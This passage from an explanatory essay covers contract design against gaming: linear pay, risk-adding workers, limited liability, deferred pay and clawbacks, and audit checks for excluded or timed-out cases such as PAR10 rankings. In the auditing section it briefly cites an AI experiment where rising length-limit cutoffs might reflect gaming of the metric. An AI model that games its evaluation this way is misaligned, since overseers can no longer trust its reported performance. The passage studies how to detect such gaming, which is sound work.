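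Eggensperger and colleagues warn against leaving out problems that no setting can solve in time. These problems give the tuning program no information, but dropping them biases the collection towards easy ones. In an earlier study, researchers had tuned the solver Lingeling on problems that reference solvers could finish in time, then tested it on the harder ones they had removed. When Eggensperger and colleagues reconstructed the experiment, tuning made Lingeling faster on the easy problems but not on the hard ones. Among the tuned settings, scores on the two sets correlated at only 0.15.

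### Paying the same share at every point

A designer can also avoid flat stretches in the reward by paying the same share of every outcome. If the manager with the January invoices earns 5% of all profit, honest booking earns a total bonus of 1 million over the two years. Delaying the invoices costs the company 100,000 and the manager 5,000, whereas under the cap the manager gained 95,000. Linear pay removes the reward for moving profit between years because the bonus rate is the same in both.

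Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, study a related advantage of linear pay. In their model, the worker sees how lucky the period has been before deciding how hard to work. Luck doesn't change the reward for extra effort under linear pay, but with a cap or a target, a worker may learn early that more effort will earn nothing.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built a 1987 model in which linear pay is optimal, but they thought it missed the main reason linear pay is popular. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, quotes their guess that the reason was "the great robustness of linear rules" and tries to show why such rules are robust. In his model, the owner knows only some of the things the worker can do and judges a contract by its worst possible result.

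Suppose the owner pays the worker a third of output and knows one way of working that would leave the worker with 400 on average, after the cost of effort. The worker will switch to an unknown method only if it leaves at least as much, so the worker's pay must average at least 400. The owner keeps twice what the worker is paid, which is at least 800 on average. If the worker's share is α, the owner is guaranteed (1 − α)/α times what the known method leaves the worker.

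A contract that pays more steeply at the top can guarantee the owner much less. Suppose output can range from 0 to 3,000, and the known method produces 1,500 and costs the worker 100. If the worker receives everything above 1,000, the known method pays the worker 500, which leaves 400 after the cost. But the worker might also have a free gamble that produces 3,000 slightly more than one time in five, and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays just over 400 on average, so the worker prefers it. Average output falls to about 600, and the owner keeps an average of about 200 instead of 1,000.

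Carroll proves that no contract that sets pay by output guarantees the owner more than the best linear one. In this example, the best share is about 26%, which guarantees the owner about 825. The theorem depends on judging contracts by their worst case, so an owner who knows fairly well what the worker can do may prefer a nonlinear contract.

### Workers who can add risk

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) reaches a similar result without assuming the worst case. In the model, a worker sees how a project is going and can then add any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. For example, an executive about to miss a profit target might cut maintenance and risk a breakdown later.

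Suppose a worker gets a bonus of 10 for an output of at least 100, and nothing otherwise. A worker whose output would be 80 can instead take a gamble with an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 0, which raises the expected bonus from 0 to 8. A worker whose output would be 50 can raise it to 5 with an even chance of 100 or 0. Workers therefore behave as if the bonus were a tenth of output, up to an output of 100, so the owner might as well offer that contract and avoid the gambles.

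In general, if v(y) is the worker's utility from the pay for an output y, gambling from an expected output of x can raise expected utility to the largest possible value of

(1 − p)v(w) + p v(z), where (1 − p)w + pz = x.

Wherever v curves upwards, this value is higher than v(x) and the worker gambles. Barron and colleagues prove that the owner can do at least as well with a contract under which v never curves upwards. If the worker is indifferent to risk but can't be charged for losses, the best contract is linear. The owner would like to concentrate pay on the best results, as in one of the contracts that Innes studied, but the worker would respond by gambling.

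If the worker dislikes risk, the best contract may flatten gradually at high outputs, because each extra unit of the worker's satisfaction costs the owner more than the last. If gambling is costly for the worker, the best contract can also curve gently upwards, as long as the curve isn't steep enough to make gambling worthwhile.

Moving sales between periods has the same effect as gambling. Suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above it. Selling a million in each of two quarters earns 100,000 in commission, but recording all 2 million in one quarter earns 150,000. Barron and colleagues cite studies by Paul Oyer and Ian Larkin that document salespeople speeding up or delaying sales in response to such incentives. Healy's comparison of companies with and without a bonus cap also supports linear pay, to the extent that the two groups of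 companies were otherwise similar.

### The cost of linear pay

A linear contract that never charges the worker for losses has to base pay on how far the result is above the worst possible one. The trader in the earlier example could choose a certain gain of 20 million or an even chance of gaining 100 million or losing 150 million. To make pay linear, the firm could add 150 million to the result and pay the trader a share of the total.

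| Contract | Pay for the safe project | Average pay for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of gains only | 2 million | 5 million |
| 10% of the result plus 150 million | 17 million | 12.5 million |
| 1% of the result plus 150 million | 1.7 million | 1.25 million |

The trader chooses the safe project under both linear contracts. The 1% contract costs the firm less than the original one, but it gives the trader only a tenth of the original reward for finding a better project. If losses could reach 1.5 billion, a 1% share measured from that point would pay the trader 15 million for breaking even.

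The alternative is to let pay fall below zero, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. The worker then bears bad luck as well as good, so a cautious worker will demand higher average pay.

### When extreme outcomes are informative

A cap or floor reduces this risk but discards evidence. Bovo and colleagues credit James Mirrlees with showing that an owner who can use rewards and punishments of any size can prevent shirking. The argument works because a very bad result can be strong evidence that the worker did not try.

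Suppose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and averages 10 if the worker makes an effort and 8 otherwise. Making the effort lowers the worker's satisfaction by 1 unit. The owner imposes a penalty when output falls below some level, and sets the penalty just large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

| Output that triggers the penalty | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | Penalty needed | Average penalty despite effort |
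|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.135% | 2.28% | 47 | 0.063 |
| Below 2 | 0.0032% | 0.135% | 759 | 0.024 |
| Below 0 | 0.00003% | 0.0032% | about 32,000 | 0.009 |

An output below 4 is 17 times as likely without effort as with it, and an output below 0 is about 110 times as likely. Making the penalty rarer and larger deters shirking equally well while costing a hard-working worker less on average. A floor on losses rules out such penalties, so the owner has to motivate the worker with larger bonuses, which Bovo and colleagues describe as an extra cost of limited liability.

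The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If a disaster pushes output below 0 once in a hundred periods, however hard the worker tries, then an output below 0 is almost as likely with effort as without it. A hard-working person would then lose about 320 units on average to a penalty for output below 0, compared with about 0.5 to a penalty for output below 4. When most extreme results come from accidents or faulty measurement, a cap or floor loses little information, and Bonham uses a similar argument to justify them. A designer therefore needs to know how strongly extreme results depend on what the agent did, which is hard to learn from a few cases.

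### Deferred pay and clawback

A company can also postpone the cutoff by measuring results over a longer period. If the owners capped the manager's profit at 20 million over two years instead of 10 million a year, the manager would gain nothing by holding back invoices in the first year. The incentive to hold them back would return at the end of the second year.

Firms use deferred pay when losses may appear long after the gains. They hold a bonus for some years and reduce it if later results are bad. With a clawback, they pay the bonus at once but can demand it back. Both methods resemble letting a learning agent count rewards beyond a time limit, except that the firm waits for real results instead of estimating them.

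For example, a trader can choose between a strategy that earns 6 million every year and one that gains 10 million in four years out of five and loses 100 million in the fifth. The risky strategy loses 12 million a year on average. If the firm pays the trader 10% of each year's gains, the trader expects 2.4 million over three years from the risky strategy and 1.8 million from the safe one. If the firm waits and pays 10% of the total gain over the three years, the risky strategy pays the trader 3 million if all three years go well and nothing otherwise. The chance of three good years is 51%, so the trader expects about 1.5 million from the risky strategy and chooses the safe one.

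The trader's pay still has a floor, because the firm can't take more than it held back. A trader who loses 100 million in the first year has no bonus left to protect in the next two. Three years is also too short to account for rare disasters. Suppose the risky strategy gains 10 million in 49 years out of 50 and loses a billion in the remaining year. The trader's expected bonus after three years is 2.8 million, still more than the safe strategy would pay. The firm would have to hold the bonuses for 26 years to change the trader's choice.

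Delaying a bonus also makes it less valuable. To someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a million in three years is worth about 750,000 today. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper describe an experiment with bank loan officers in India. Strong performance pay led the officers to examine applications more carefully and make more profitable lending decisions, but delaying the pay weakened this effect.

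The evidence on clawbacks shows that their effect depends on what triggers them. In 2012 Lilian Chan and colleagues found that American companies corrected their published accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. In a 2015 study, they found that managers relied less on accounting adjustments but more on changes to the business itself, such as cutting research spending, and that total manipulation of profit did not fall. Because the companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily, other reforms they made at the same time may explain part of both results.

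In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires listed companies to recover excess bonuses from executives after certain corrections to the companies' accounts, whether or not the executives were at fault. A clawback that applies only after such corrections can't recover a bonus based on accurate accounts, even if the underlying investment later fails.

### What an auditor can check

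An auditor can start by tracking the share of cases past the cutoff. In Skywork's experiment, accuracy among finished answers improved while the share of answers cut off at the length limit kept rising. A rising share doesn't prove gaming, because the cases may have become harder. The rise is more suspicious if it occurs mainly where the agent gains from it, as when Florida schools classified extra pupils as disabled, or if cases cluster just inside a deadline.

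The auditor can then recalculate the score with other values for the missing cases. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) includes such a check for three methods of working out how a system behaves. The researchers ran each method on 240 randomly generated problems with a limit of 300 seconds, then counted each stopped run as if it had taken one, two or ten times the limit. The methods ranked in the same order each time. The third column shows the average time for finished runs alone, derived from their figures.

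| Method | Problems solved | Finished runs only (seconds) | Stopped runs at the limit (seconds) | PAR10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 19.6 | 196 | 1,895 |
| TCT | 175 | 20.8 | 96 | 828 |
| CL | 213 | 23.3 | 54 | 358 |

Leaving out the stopped runs would have reversed the ranking and made the method that solved the fewest problems look fastest. CL probably has a slower average because it finished harder problems that the others could not.

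An auditor doesn't need to try every penalty factor. Raising the factor by one increases each method's score by the limit times its share of stopped runs. If one method is ahead when stopped runs count at the limit and also has fewer of them, it stays ahead at every higher factor. CL meets both conditions. In the example of A and B, each solver meets only one, so the auditor should report that the ranking changes at a factor of 2.7 and ask the users whether an answer is worth more than 520 seconds of computing.

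An auditor can sometimes find out what the missing cases were worth by following a random sample of them to the end. Researchers can give some stopped runs more time, and a hospital can check which patients were still alive after a year. This works only if the organisation keeps a record of every case it leaves out of the score, so that the agent can't choose which ones the auditor sees.
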